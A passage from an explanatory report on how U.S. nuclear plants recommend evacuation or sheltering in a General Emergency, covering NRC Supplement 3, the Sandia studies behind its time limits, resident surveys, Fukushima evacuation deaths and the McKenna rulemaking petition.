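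The NRC and the industry also differ on whether weather should affect the recommendation. The NRC and FEMA warn that heavy rain or snow, still air or a temperature inversion (a layer of warm air that traps the air below it) can change how well sheltering works and make evacuation preferable. The Nuclear Energy Institute's task force reviewed the technical studies, found no support for changing a rapid-accident recommendation because of extreme weather, and told licensees they need not consider it.

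### Can people get out?

If the accident is not rapid, the crew decides whether there is an impediment to evacuation. The Nuclear Energy Institute reserves the term for something that would stop a large part of an area's population from leaving, so a single blocked road does not count. If there is an impediment, the crew recommends sheltering for everyone within 2 miles and for people up to 5 miles downwind. If the plant is still in a General Emergency once the impediment is gone, the crew recommends the staged evacuation.

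The crew doesn't have to look for impediments, because the licensee and the offsite officials agree in advance on what counts as one and how long it lasts. They need to settle three main subjects.

The most common impediment is a lack of traffic control. Police need time to staff junctions and close roads, so they will not be in position if the first notice of the accident is a General Emergency. Officials therefore decide how long the police need, perhaps an hour, and which emergency class starts the countdown. When the agreed time is up, the crew changes its recommendation to evacuation without calling to check that the police are in place. At many sites, so few people live within 2 miles that they could leave without traffic control, and officials may decide not to treat its absence as an impediment.

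When an accident worsens slowly, officials have time to take precautions early. At many sites they plan to do so at a Site Area Emergency, by sounding the sirens, closing schools and parks, and preparing special facilities for a possible evacuation, for example. The NRC reviewed the Site Area Emergencies declared between 1980 and the time of the supplement and found that none had required such precautions. It still considers them prudent for the more serious accidents in its planning basis.

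In an armed attack, officials may prefer that people near the plant shelter at first, presumably to keep them away from the attackers and out of the way of the police. The licensee and officials agree on this beforehand, and may also agree on when to switch from sheltering to evacuation. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggests consulting the police and considering a significant release, or the potential for one, as the trigger for the switch. NRC staff were wary of giving the control room so much to work out. They thought it might be better for the licensee to pass on the radiological information and let officials change the decision.

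The crew considers snow, wildfire or earthquake damage only if officials have already reported a problem, such as roads closed by deep snow. It has no duty to find out about these conditions itself. Officials may choose to leave weather out of the plant's procedure and consider it when they decide on protective actions.

NEI 12-10 adds a fourth impediment that Supplement 3 does not cover, which is a short release. If operators deliberately vent the containment, for example, people may be better off indoors until the release ends. NRC staff found it hard to imagine a control-room crew venting the containment before a General Emergency had been in place for some time, and suggested leaving this case to the larger emergency team that arrives later.

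NRC staff wanted all these agreements reduced to a few simple checks for the control room, such as whether the General Emergency came within an hour of the first emergency declaration, whether there is an armed attack, and whether the state has closed the roads. They were willing to drop even these checks if the officials agreed.

### Is the plant still in a General Emergency?

Before the crew recommends evacuating people 2 to 5 miles downwind, it checks whether the plant still meets any of the conditions for a General Emergency. This can be a different condition from the one that led to the declaration. In an example from NRC staff, operators have brought the water in the reactor back above the fuel, but the evacuation should go ahead because a radiation monitor inside the containment now reads high enough to justify a General Emergency by itself.

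If operators have restored cooling and the plant no longer meets any of the conditions, the larger evacuation may be unnecessary. The licensee still has to project doses and look for contamination. It then recommends action only where doses could exceed the EPA's protective action guides.

The time for this check comes from the evacuation time estimate. After its first recommendation to offsite officials, the licensee waits for the estimated 2-mile evacuation time to pass, then acts. The NRC and FEMA do not expect it to verify that the people within 2 miles have left. If a crash has closed the main road, the procedure could therefore send a second group of cars into the queue. This weakness is probably small, because the extra emergency staff who should have arrived by then may confer with officials before extending the evacuation.

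### Why the crew does not consult first

Supplement 3 states that the NRC "in no case" intends a licensee to delay a recommendation to confer with offsite officials during a General Emergency. Officials cannot start on their own decision until they have the notice, so consulting them first would leave them less time to decide and to alert the public. The consultation would also mostly cover matters they had already settled with the licensee. The NRC and FEMA expect licensees to develop the procedure in partnership with those officials, and they regard the approved version as the licensee's commitment to send recommendations immediately and in the agreed manner. If officials refuse to help with the planning, the licensee can take the necessary information from the officials' FEMA-approved emergency plans.

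Licensees and officials may still disagree after planning together. The Nuclear Energy Institute expects licensees to base their recommendation on technical information even where officials intend to order something else. NRC staff took a similar view because officials weigh many factors, some of which are not technical. A licensee that simply repeated the officials' plan would give them no independent advice, although it could be awkward for the licensee to recommend one thing and the governor to order another.

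The supplement is voluntary. A licensee may use another method if it gives the NRC enough information to verify that the method meets the regulations, and existing plants may keep methods that the NRC accepted earlier. NRC staff cannot treat a departure from the supplement as a violation unless the licensee has made the supplement part of its licensing basis, the set of commitments on which its licence rests. However, if a licensee requests a licence change to which the supplement is directly relevant, staff may ask the licensee to follow the supplement or provide an equivalent.

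### From the diagram to a plant's procedure

The NRC and FEMA warn against using the diagram without adapting it to the site. NEI 12-10 provides a worksheet for this, which turns each box into questions with space for answers and dates. The plant's emergency manager and the offsite officials sign its cover page. For traffic control, for example, the worksheet records whether officials consider it an impediment, in which areas, for how long, and from which emergency class they would start counting.

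Most of the questions do not appear in the finished procedure. If its writer has already looked up the evacuation time and compared it with 2 hours, the crew needs only the result, and perhaps a different one for the night.

The worksheet has separate day and night times for people within 2 miles, but only the longest time for those 2 to 5 miles away. NRC staff thought both areas should have separate day and night guidance, even though this complicates the procedure.

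A plant may have one procedure for the control room and a fuller one for its augmented emergency organization, the specialists who come in after the declaration. Control-room staff must be able to follow theirs without discussion or complicated judgment. The specialists can run more dose calculations and talk to officials.

Under NEI 12-10, a licensee may also decide against staged evacuation if it records a justification. NRC staff knew of no technical basis for thinking that the older approach, evacuating the whole keyhole at once, protects people better. To keep that approach, a licensee would need to analyze various accidents at its own site, and the NRC could inspect the analysis.

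### One site, two accidents

At a hypothetical plant, 90 percent of the people within 2 miles can leave in 1 hour 45 minutes, and 90 percent of those 2 to 5 miles downwind can leave in 3 hours 20 minutes. These times apply day and night. An earlier Site Area Emergency has given the police time to set up traffic control. At 14:00, instruments show that the plant has crossed the threshold for a General Emergency.

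The table assumes that the crew uses the full 15 minutes for each of its steps, that officials follow the crew's advice and alert the public 15 minutes after each recommendation, and that the evacuation times start from that alert.

| Time | Ordinary General Emergency | Rapid accident |
|---|---|---|
| 14:15 | Crew declares | Crew declares |
| 14:30 | Crew recommends evacuation within 2 miles and sheltering 2 to 5 miles downwind; others monitor and prepare | Crew recommends evacuation within 2 miles and sheltering 2 to 10 miles downwind; others monitor and prepare |
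| 14:45 | Officials alert the public | Officials alert the public |
| 16:15 | Conditions remain, so the licensee recommends evacuation 2 to 5 miles downwind | No scheduled change |
| 16:30 | 90 percent of people within 2 miles have left; officials tell those 2 to 5 miles downwind to go | 90 percent of people within 2 miles have left; those downwind stay indoors |
| 19:50 | 90 percent of people 2 to 5 miles downwind have left | People downwind leave when emergency staff judge it safer |

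In the rapid accident, people within 2 miles evacuate because their estimated evacuation time of 1 hour 45 minutes is within the 2-hour limit. People 2 to 5 miles downwind shelter because theirs is 3 hours 20 minutes, which is over the 3-hour limit.

At this site, the first recommendation for people within 5 miles is the same in both accidents. If the crew failed to recognize a rapid accident, the mistake at 14:30 would affect only people 5 to 10 miles downwind, who would monitor and prepare when they should be sheltering. The more dangerous mistake would come at 16:15, when the ordinary procedure could send people 2 to 5 miles downwind out into the plume. By then, two hours after the declaration, the licensee would have had time to see that a large release was under way.

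The rule of answering no when in doubt is therefore fairly safe here. It would be riskier at a plant where people within 2 miles needed 2 hours 30 minutes to leave. In a rapid accident there, the crew should tell them to shelter, but would tell them to evacuate if it mistook the accident for an ordinary one.

The invented plant's evacuation time estimate is also only 15 minutes under the 2-hour limit. If a housing development or a closed bridge added 20 minutes, the advice in a rapid accident would change from evacuation to sheltering for everyone within 2 miles.

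Now suppose that the General Emergency is the first declaration of the day, and that officials have asked for an hour to set up traffic control after the licensee notifies them. In an ordinary General Emergency, the crew would recommend at 14:30 that people shelter within 2 miles and up to 5 miles downwind. At 15:30 it would change the recommendation to evacuation for people within 2 miles, and at 17:15 the licensee would extend the evacuation downwind. Each stage of the evacuation would start an hour later than in the table, but police would be in place to keep traffic moving.

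### Expanding the area

The licensee continues to project doses after the first recommendation, and recommends action in further areas if doses there could exceed the EPA's guides. The strongest basis for doing so is a projection from the monitors on the plant's release points, confirmed by field survey teams. The monitor readings can be enough if other evidence, such as the condition of the plant, confirms a release. The licensee should not delay unduly while waiting for the survey teams.

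The decision is harder when the containment is holding a lot of radioactive material but leaking only at about the rate its design allows, and the wind turns towards a different town. If the licensee believes the containment may fail, it should recommend action for the people now downwind. If it finds that neither the current release nor the material in the containment could cause doses above the EPA's guides, it should not expand the area just because the wind has changed.

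The industry and the NRC disagreed about how sure the licensee has to be. Under NEI 12-10, the augmented emergency team would extend the recommendation to newly downwind sectors on the basis of plant conditions unless it could answer yes to four questions:

- Does it understand the plant conditions that could damage the core further?
- Does it understand the path by which radioactive material is escaping?
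- Does it know the present and forecast weather, and how they affect its dose projections?
- Do measurements outside the plant, if there are any, support relying on those projections?

NRC staff objected that the team was unlikely to settle all four to everyone's satisfaction until the plant was fully under control. On a coast where the wind shifts between onshore and offshore each day, the evacuation might spread with each shift, sector by sector, until the whole circle was empty, even if the containment held little that could escape. The guideline calls for balancing radiation exposure against the risks of evacuation, but I find no good answer in it to this objection.

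NRC staff accepted a simpler rule for the control room. If the wind shifts, the crew may extend its first recommendation to the newly affected sectors 2 to 5 miles away based on plant conditions alone.

### Changing and ending the actions

Who may change an action depends on the reason for the change. The licensee updates its recommendation when the plant or the projected doses change, or when an agreed period for traffic control runs out. If snow or another blockage kept people indoors, state or local officials decide when the roads are safe enough for them to leave.

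People who shelter too long in a contaminated area after a rapid accident receive a radiation dose they could have avoided. Supplement 3 gives only a general condition for ending sheltering, which is that leaving has become "safer". NEI 12-10 defines this as the time when the augmented emergency teams of both the licensee and the offsite governments are at work. That definition establishes who will make the judgment but not what radiation level would justify leaving, so each site has to write its own guidance on the level. NRC staff pointed out that people 2 to 5 or 5 to 10 miles from the plant might need to leave before those closest to it, depending on where the plume had passed.

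Only state or local officials can end the protective actions. The licensee may downgrade or terminate the General Emergency, but it should consult widely first. This process is slower than the declaration, which the crew had to make alone and within minutes. The extra time is reasonable because a premature all-clear could bring people back to homes near a plant that was still capable of a release.

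### What commenters objected to

The NRC published a draft of the supplement in March 2010 and received 353 written comments. In *Public Comment Analysis and Adjudication* (2011), NRC staff members Jessica Kratchman and Randolph Sullivan replied to each comment and sorted them by subject. The largest share, 34 percent, concerned implementation, such as the resources needed and how the NRC would enforce the supplement. About 25 percent concerned the development of protective actions, and similar shares concerned evacuation and documentation or editing. Another 11 percent concerned coordination with federal, state and local officials. The shares total more than 100 percent, so some comments must fall under more than one subject.

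Kratchman and Sullivan thought that tight state and local budgets might explain the concern about resources. The final supplement is voluntary for licensees, which limits the burden on them. This limits the burden on counties less, because their planners may feel obliged to join the discussions if the local licensee adopts the supplement.

Several commenters objected to a long appendix on public messages. STARS, an alliance of plant operators, found the contents valuable but wanted them in a separate document. The NRC agreed in part and deleted or moved some of the material. Another commenter pointed out that telephone networks become unusable when everyone calls at once. The NRC agreed and said this was why the draft suggested removing the use of telephones from residents' information brochures.

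The utility Progress Energy argued that explaining terms such as "staged evacuation" and "shadow evacuation" in brochures would only confuse readers. It cited an NRC survey in which 42 percent of the residents who said they might need help to evacuate did not know that they could register for it. The company reasoned that if residents were missing information already in the brochure, a longer one would not help. The NRC disagreed, saying that better messages make protective actions more effective, and the final supplement still calls for brochures to explain both terms. The survey result is a good reason to doubt that a brochure will be enough. But staged evacuation depends on people 2 to 5 miles away staying indoors while their neighbors leave, and they are more likely to do that if someone has told them why.

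## The evidence for evacuating, sheltering and moving people in stages

Before 2011, nearly every General Emergency led to the same advice. Under the 1996 draft of Supplement 3, licensees recommended evacuating everyone within 2 miles of the plant and up to 5 miles downwind, all at once, and reserved sheltering for unusual cases such as severe weather. Some licensees designed notification forms that restricted the use of sheltering.

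People near some crowded sites doubted that an evacuation could finish in time, and NRC staff suspected that staying indoors might be safer in a fast accident. A study to test this began in 2004, and Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, carried it out with NRC staff. Tony McMurtray, who led one of the NRC's emergency preparedness branches, told the agency's reactor safety advisers in 2007 that the aim was to find out whether other actions could reduce the public's dose. The NRC published the study in three volumes between 2007 and 2010 as *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3* (NUREG/CR-6953). The first volume compares strategies, the second covers what residents say they would do, and the third derives the time limits for a rapid accident.

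### A hypothetical site with 80,000 people

For the first volume, the NRC and Sandia modelled a hypothetical site with 100 residents per square kilometre, spread evenly, which puts about 80,000 people within 10 miles. They used weather records from Moline, Illinois, and ran 543 weather trials to represent a year. They assumed evacuation times of 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours for the whole zone.

The analysts took two releases from earlier studies of severe accidents. In one, coolant escapes through a path that bypasses the containment, and the release starts 40 minutes after the declaration and lasts about 6 hours. In the other, a fire leads to venting of the containment, and the release starts 3 hours after the declaration and lasts about 10 hours. The analysts then swapped the starting times to create two more releases, which let them separate the effect of timing from that of size. They conceded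 that the original figures, from 1990, were based on outdated methods. But they argued that the comparison depended mainly on timing, and that the sizes only had to be right to within a factor of ten.

Immediate evacuation, straight outward, served as the baseline. Against it they tested:

- sheltering for 2, 4 or 8 hours in whatever building people were in, followed by evacuation;
- sheltering for the same periods in a sturdier building nearby, such as a school gymnasium, followed by evacuation;
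- a staged evacuation.

After sheltering, people left either straight outward or sideways, at right angles to the plume. Including the baseline, there were 14 cases for each evacuation time. The analysts counted deaths within a year caused by a very large dose, and fatal cancers later in life.

In the rapid accident, both kinds of sheltering and the staged evacuation did better than immediate evacuation at all four evacuation times. The NRC concluded that immediate evacuation is best in such an accident only if it takes less than about 4 hours. In the slower accidents, some form of evacuation was best. Staging the evacuation helped in every case, though sometimes only slightly.

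The 4-hour figure is weaker than it looks because it was the shortest evacuation time the analysts tried. Sheltering already did better than evacuation at 4 hours, so the first volume could not show how short an evacuation must be to become the better choice.

The result for staging also partly reflects an assumption that staging lets people travel the first 2 miles faster. The computer model could not hold some people indoors while others drove, so the analysts imitated staging by changing the speeds. In the 4-hour case, ordinary evacuees covered the whole 10 miles at 2.5 miles per hour. In the staged version, they covered the first 2 miles at 6.8 miles per hour and slowed down later, so they got 2 miles away in about 18 minutes instead of 48. Getting away from a reactor sooner reduces the dose, but the dose model did not simulate traffic, so the analysis did not test whether empty roads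 would speed people up that much.

### Why a house can be safer than a car

A car gives almost no protection against breathing in radioactive material. In the first volume, the analysts assumed that people in a car inhale 98 percent of what they would inhale outdoors. A closed house starts with clean air and lets contaminated air in gradually. If *a* is the number of times per hour that the house exchanges its air, and the plume stays overhead for *t* hours, the average share of the outdoor concentration that people inside breathe is

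1 − (1 − e^(−*at*)) / (*at*)

For an ordinary house, the analysts set *a* at 0.7. The share is then 46 percent over 2 hours, 66 percent over 4 hours and 82 percent over 8 hours, so the protection weakens over time.

Suppose a plume arrives just as people are able to leave and stays for 4 hours, and that someone outdoors would receive 1 rem per hour from breathing. People who drive away are in the plume until they get out of it or it passes. People who shelter stay inside for all 4 hours, then leave as soon as the plume has gone and receive no dose on the way out. The calculation leaves out radiation from the cloud and from the ground.

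| Choice | Dose if the drive takes 1 hour | Dose if the drive takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.98 rem | 3.92 rem |
| Stay indoors for 2 hours, then leave | 1.90 rem | 2.88 rem |
| Stay indoors for 4 hours, then leave | 2.64 rem | 2.64 rem |

With these assumptions, leaving at once is better if the drive takes less than about 2 hours 40 minutes. Warning time matters just as much. If the plume arrived an hour and a half after people set out, the 4-hour drive would expose them to about 2.45 rem, and leaving at once would again be better than staying indoors.

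The analysts assumed that the gymnasium exchanges air more slowly, so sheltering there would reduce the dose over 4 hours to about 1.5 rem. They also allowed an hour for people to pack and get there, which is a long time if the release starts 40 minutes after the declaration.

### How the NRC arrived at 2 hours and 3 hours

For the third volume, the NRC and Sandia used the populations and weather of two sites, one with more than 200,000 people in its zone and one with about 50,000. They also chose two newer releases that become substantial 30 to 42 minutes after operators become aware of the General Emergency. Rapid releases were hard to find, and the NRC had found no credible accident of this kind in several studies then under way.

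The analysts modeled people leaving at different times and traveling at 1, 2 or 3 miles per hour. They assumed that nobody acts in the first 30 minutes, while the plant and the authorities pass on the warning. The table gives the risk of early death for people who start within 2 miles of the plant at the larger site, in the longer of the two releases. Risks are scaled so that the highest in any of the early-death calculations is 1.

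| Departure after the start of the accident | At 1 mph | At 2 mph | At 3 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 2 hours | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 hours | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 4 hours | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Evacuation speed largely decides whether people should leave at once. At 1 mile per hour, they do better to wait indoors for 3 hours, while at 3 miles per hour, leaving immediately carries almost no risk. The worst choice at every speed is to leave partway through sheltering. People who stay in for an hour or two and then drive off can have a far higher risk than those who left immediately.

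A value of 0.13 means 13 percent of the highest risk the analysts found, not a 13 percent chance of dying. This is what the NRC means by "relative efficacy". The analysts did not publish the highest risk as an absolute number. The figures can be used to rank strategies for the same release, but not to calculate the number of lives saved or the likelihood of the accident. They also can't be used to weigh early deaths against later cancers, because the analysts scaled each kind of harm to its own maximum.

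To turn these results into time limits, the analysts took the latest departure at which the risk was still low and added the driving time. At the smaller site, in the shorter release, people 2 to 5 miles away who drove at 1 mile per hour had a risk of 0.02 if they left after 2 hours and 0.05 if they left after 3 hours. The analysts treated 2 hours as the latest acceptable departure and added 3 hours of driving, which gave a limit of 5 hours. If they had required a risk of 0.01, the limit would have been 4 hours 30 minutes.

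They repeated this for both sites, releases and kinds of harm. Evacuation was better than sheltering if it took less than the time shown:

| Site and kind of harm | Within 2 miles, longer release | Within 2 miles, shorter release | 2 to 5 miles, longer release | 2 to 5 miles, shorter release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger site, early deaths | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Larger site, later cancers | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
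| Smaller site, early deaths | 2 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Smaller site, later cancers | Almost no harm at any time tested | Almost no harm at any time tested | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |

The national limits of 2 and 3 hours match the results for early deaths at the smaller site in the longer release. The NRC gave that site more weight because most American plants have medium or low populations around them, and it gave early deaths more weight than cancers, as planners had done since 1978. When the two actions gave nearly equal results, the analysts chose evacuation because they could not be sure that people would get indoors in time, stay there and hear when to leave. They also moderated the limits because such accidents are very unlikely. The NRC described the limits as professional judgment.

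The limits suit the larger site less well. At the invented plant in the previous section, 90 percent of the people within 2 miles could leave in 1 hour 45 minutes, so the crew would recommend evacuation in a rapid accident. But if that plant resembled the larger site and had the longer release, sheltering would be better by the NRC's own figures. The licensee of a crowded site should probably calculate its own limits.

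Two further weaknesses in the model seem to favour sheltering. It assumed that houses protect people equally well however long they stay inside, although real houses leak, and that evacuees drive more slowly than they really would. The NRC argued that the second assumption partly offsets the first, presumably because people who shelter have to drive later. But slow driving adds most to the estimated dose of people who leave at once and meet the plume on the road. The analysts also preferred evacuation in close cases, which biases the results the other way, but nobody has shown that the two biases cancel out.

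### What residents say they would do

The model in the first volume covers only people who follow instructions. To find out how realistic that was, the NRC held focus groups with residents and emergency workers and commissioned a national telephone survey of people living in the zones, with a target of about 800 completed interviews. It concluded that residents would generally follow instructions, including an instruction to evacuate in stages, and that clear communication during the emergency could increase compliance.

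The survey also revealed a gap in planning for people with disabilities or similar needs who live at home. Supplement 3 reports that they may make up 6 percent of the zone's population, but fewer than a third of them had registered with local authorities. In a zone of 80,000 people, about 4,800 residents might need help, and at least 3,200 of them would be missing from the county's list. Most said they would be willing to tell the authorities. Emergency planners told the NRC that some people don't register because they expect a friend to help, worry about who will see their data, or don't think of themselves as having special needs. Linn County in Iowa nearly doubled its registrations by working through local service groups.

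Sheltering is harder for people than leaving, and their stated intentions to shelter are less encouraging. The NRC's first volume cites a 2004 survey by Lasker of 2,545 households about a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. Only 60 percent said they would stay in their building for as long as officials told them to. Another 20 percent said they would leave to look after relatives or because they would feel safer elsewhere. If people did the same in a rapid reactor accident, many would leave at the worst time.

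There is even less agreement about people outside the zone, who receive no annual brochure. Marist Poll's *Indian Point Evacuation Plan* (2002), which the campaign group Riverkeeper has published, found that 60 percent of residents outside the zone but within 50 miles, an area that includes New York City, said they would try to evacuate. Inside the zone, 73 percent of parents said they would try to collect their children from school or child care. The poll came soon after the attacks of September 2001, when fear of an attack on the plant was high, and many people who say they would leave may not do so. But even if only a fraction of the 60 percent left, they would put a great many cars on the road.

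### What happened in real evacuations

Real evacuations give a calmer picture. In an earlier study for the NRC, published in 2005, Sandia examined 50 American evacuations from floods, fires, chemical releases and other hazards. The NRC's first volume summarizes the results:

- Shadow evacuations occurred in 36 percent of the cases, but they affected traffic in only a few large natural disasters.
- Some people refused to leave in half of the cases, though they generally made up less than 1 percent of those affected.
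- Evacuees generally followed instructions and did not panic.

Dotson and Jones (2005), in *NRC Studies on Protective Actions*, report that there is an evacuation somewhere in the United States about once every three weeks. They conclude that shadow evacuations don't generally interfere with protective actions.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to a reactor. Zeigler and Johnson argued in 1984 that people would over-respond to a nuclear accident. Sorensen disagreed two years later, arguing that people respond to the risk they perceive to themselves and weigh their alternatives. Stallings found that the voluntary evacuation at Three Mile Island was much like those in natural disasters. In its first volume, the NRC acknowledges the disagreement and warns that it could be risky to assume an ordinary response to a deliberate nuclear attack. The 50 cases are good evidence that most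 people cooperate, but weaker evidence about the size of a shadow evacuation, because radiation frightens people at distances where a flood would not.

Under the NRC's 2011 guidance on evacuation time estimates, licensees assume that 20 percent of residents outside the evacuated area, out to 15 miles from the plant, leave anyway. In modelling published by the NRC, the share of people who join this "shadow evacuation" falls with distance until it approaches zero. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC did not adequately understand shadow evacuation at reactor sites, according to NIRS's *GAO Report Finds NRC Does Not Understand, Nor Do Its Regs Adequately* (2013), a press release from a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The criticism is fair when applied to the NRC's survey, which questioned people inside the zones,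 because the extra traffic would come largely from outside them.

NIRS also complained that the auditors had ignored the public's wish for protection from cancer as well as from immediate radiation injury. The third volume does give cancer less weight, but giving it more would not necessarily mean moving more people. At the larger site, the limits based on cancer are shorter than those based on early deaths, so using them would keep more people indoors during a rapid accident.

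### How long evacuations take

Evacuating a full 10-mile zone often takes more than 8 hours and can take more than 20. The estimates are sensitive to small changes. In a study of a hurricane area in North Carolina, delaying the buses from 10 to 40 minutes after the warning increased travel time on the road by 141 percent.

A decision can also depend on which evacuation time officials use. In an example from the third volume, 90 percent of residents are out after about 5 hours 15 minutes, but the last residents take about 9 hours. If officials expect a release in 6 hours and use the 9-hour figure, they may tell everyone to shelter, although the vast majority could have left before the plume arrived. More than 20 plants have evacuation time estimates with a similar pattern.

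Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 showed problems that a single evacuation time may not reflect. Hospitals and nursing homes each had a plan, but many relied on the same ambulance or bus company. More than 4,000 people left Galveston, Texas, on public buses before Rita. With their belongings on board, each bus held only about half its rated number of passengers, so a county that plans by seat count could need twice as many buses as it expects.

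### From one recommendation to several

Because of the study, the NRC stopped treating every General Emergency as a severe accident with an early release. A plant can declare one because it has lost outside power for too long, before any fuel is damaged. For events of this kind and for losses of coolant, the first volume estimates that core damage is 100 to 10,000 times rarer than the events that might lead to it, and that containment failure is about ten times rarer still. The NRC distrusted the absolute frequencies behind these ratios but thought the ratios themselves might be right. If they are, following the 1996 advice would usually have meant evacuating people living 2 to 5 miles from the plant when no release followed.

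The NRC's reactor safety advisers backed a revision in 2007 but warned against strategies so complicated that they would slow decisions in an emergency. Commissioner Jaczko approved the revision and looked forward to the work on how the public would receive the new advice (*Commissioner Jaczko's Comments on SECY-07-0225*). The NRC and FEMA went ahead after the survey (*Report Focuses on Nuclear Plant Accident Response*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2008). According to the 2010 draft, the new decision diagram reflects the probabilities "in a qualitative manner".

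Dose is only part of the case for staging in an ordinary General Emergency. The NRC also values staging because it reduces the work of reception centres and causes less disruption for people who may never need to move. But it puts people 2 to 5 miles downwind at greater risk if the reactor gets worse while they wait. In the earlier example, they start to leave at 16:30, whereas the 1996 advice would have had them leave at 14:45. If the containment failed at 16:00, they would have lost most of the warning that the early declaration was meant to give them.

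## Whether the protective action could do more harm than the radiation

When the NRC compared evacuation with sheltering, it counted the people whom radiation would kill but not those who might die because of the move, such as a nursing-home patient who spends a winter night on a bus. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, evacuation and displacement killed far more members of the public than researchers have been able to attribute to radiation.

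### The deaths at Fukushima

On the evening of 11 March, the Japanese government told people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave. Within a day it had extended the order to 20 kilometres, an area with about 78,000 residents. Hospitals there were poorly prepared to move all their patients. Futaba Hospital and a nearby nursing home were both less than 5 kilometres from the reactors. On 14 March, buses took bedridden people from the two sites on a detour of about 230 kilometres to a school gymnasium without medical equipment, and some died on the way. The Japanese parliament's investigation concluded that at least 60 patients from the area died that month from complications of the evacuation.

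The official toll is much larger. Municipalities in Fukushima Prefecture have certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", which is more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. When a bereaved family applies for condolence money, a local panel, usually including doctors and lawyers, decides whether the disaster hastened the death, for example through exhaustion, interrupted treatment or suicide. Across the whole disaster area, about nine in ten of those certified were over 65.

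This figure includes people whose homes the tsunami destroyed, so it is not a count of deaths from the nuclear evacuation. The panels also did not all apply the same standard. Miyagi Prefecture, which suffered more from the tsunami but had no nuclear evacuation zone, certified a little over 900 such deaths. The long displacement around the reactors probably explains much of the difference, but the certificates are not enough to determine how much.

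The evidence is clearer for the frailest group, nursing home residents. In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2013), Shuhei Nomura and colleagues used the records of 715 residents of five homes in Minamisoma, a city north of the plant. Residents died at about 2.7 times the earlier rate after the disaster, and the ratio for individual homes ranged from 0.77, which is no increase, to 2.88. Distance travelled made no meaningful difference, but the first move out of the original home was more dangerous than later ones. The before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of cold, shortages and the earthquake, but the spread between homes suggests that much depended on how each one carried out the move and cared for residents afterwards.

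The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation estimated in its 2013 report that the Fukushima evacuation spared adults up to about 50 millisieverts (5 rem), which is the top of the EPA's range for evacuation. It also spared the thyroids of one-year-olds up to an estimated 750 milligray or so, a large dose for that gland. By a common rule of thumb, each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. If all 78,000 people in the 20-kilometre zone had avoided the full 50 millisieverts, the evacuation would have prevented about 200 fatal cancers (78,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 195), but most of them avoided a smaller dose.

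Counting deaths gives equal weight to a 90-year-old who dies because of an evacuation and a child who would have died of cancer at 50. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (2015), by Michio Murakami and colleagues, instead estimates the life expectancy lost among residents and staff of nursing homes in Minamisoma. It puts the loss from the hasty evacuation at about 11,000 person-days, roughly twice the loss that radiation would have caused if everyone had stayed and received 100 millisieverts.

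These comparisons rely on knowledge that nobody had on 12 March. Most of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, and a different wind would have raised the doses on land. It was reasonable to tell healthy people close to a melting reactor to leave. The case for putting bedridden patients on ordinary buses the same week was much weaker. If staff could stay and get supplies, they could have kept the patients indoors until proper transport and a receiving hospital were ready.

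### What McKenna asked for

In June 2020 Thomas McKenna, who had worked on emergency response at the NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), petitioned the NRC to change its rules (PRM-50-123). He asked it to ensure that the protective actions in a General Emergency would probably do more good than harm, given the health risks of both the radiation and the actions. The NRC divided the petition into four issues and partly agreed with him on each in July 2025.

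| McKenna's point | NRC's answer |
|---|---|
| The rules and guidance are out of date and ignore the harm done by protective actions | They could reflect newer accident studies, but following them would not cause excess evacuations and deaths |
| Officials and the public have no tools for weighing one hazard against the other | Supplement 3 takes account of risk, but the NRC did not optimize it for this purpose |
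| The regulations do not state that protective actions should do more good than harm | True, though the EPA's manual contains the principle; the NRC would consider adding it |
| Displacement after a General Emergency may kill more people than the radiation | Its own research supports this for prolonged displacement |

McKenna estimated that displacement triggered by a General Emergency declaration might kill 12 times as many members of the public as the radiation from a representative accident would. For elderly residents of care facilities, he put the ratio at 15. For displacement triggered by projected doses above the EPA's guides, he estimated 24 to 600 deaths among the public, and 30 to 750 among elderly care residents, for every radiation death prevented. He added that some states may act at doses lower than the EPA's, which would make the balance worse.

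Both comparisons weigh deaths from displacement, the first against deaths from radiation and the second against the deaths that displacement prevents. The second is the better test of whether to move people, because someone who leaves late or returns early may still receive part of the dose.

A simple calculation shows why the ratios can be so high. Suppose 10,000 people evacuate and each avoids 1 rem, the dose at which the EPA advises officials to start protective action. By the rule of thumb used above, this prevents about five fatal cancers over their lifetimes. If 50 of the 10,000 live in nursing homes and the evacuation kills one in ten of them, it causes as many deaths as it prevents. If each person avoided 5 rem instead, the evacuation would prevent about 25 fatal cancers, far more than the five deaths it caused. The result therefore depends heavily on the dose people would have received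 and on what happens to a small number of very frail people. A fivefold error in the projected dose, which is easily possible early in an accident, could change whether evacuating saves lives overall.

McKenna wanted the NRC to replace its current basis with a probabilistic study of protective strategies that included early and late radiation effects, the health effects of displacement and how the public might respond. He also asked the NRC to avoid deliberately pessimistic assumptions. That request is central because a pessimistic dose estimate is cautious only if moving people is harmless.

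### The comments and the NRC's decision

The petition drew 14 comments from five parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute and a private citizen generally supported it. Two campaign groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Nuclear Energy Oversight Project, generally opposed it, and the fifth party took no position.

One supportive commenter warned that even realistic dose projections could lead to harmful evacuations, because the EPA's guides are set far below the doses that injure people. The NRC disagreed, replying that realistic projections are more likely to prevent unnecessary moves. The EPA encourages analysts to use realistic inputs, although its default calculation is pessimistic.

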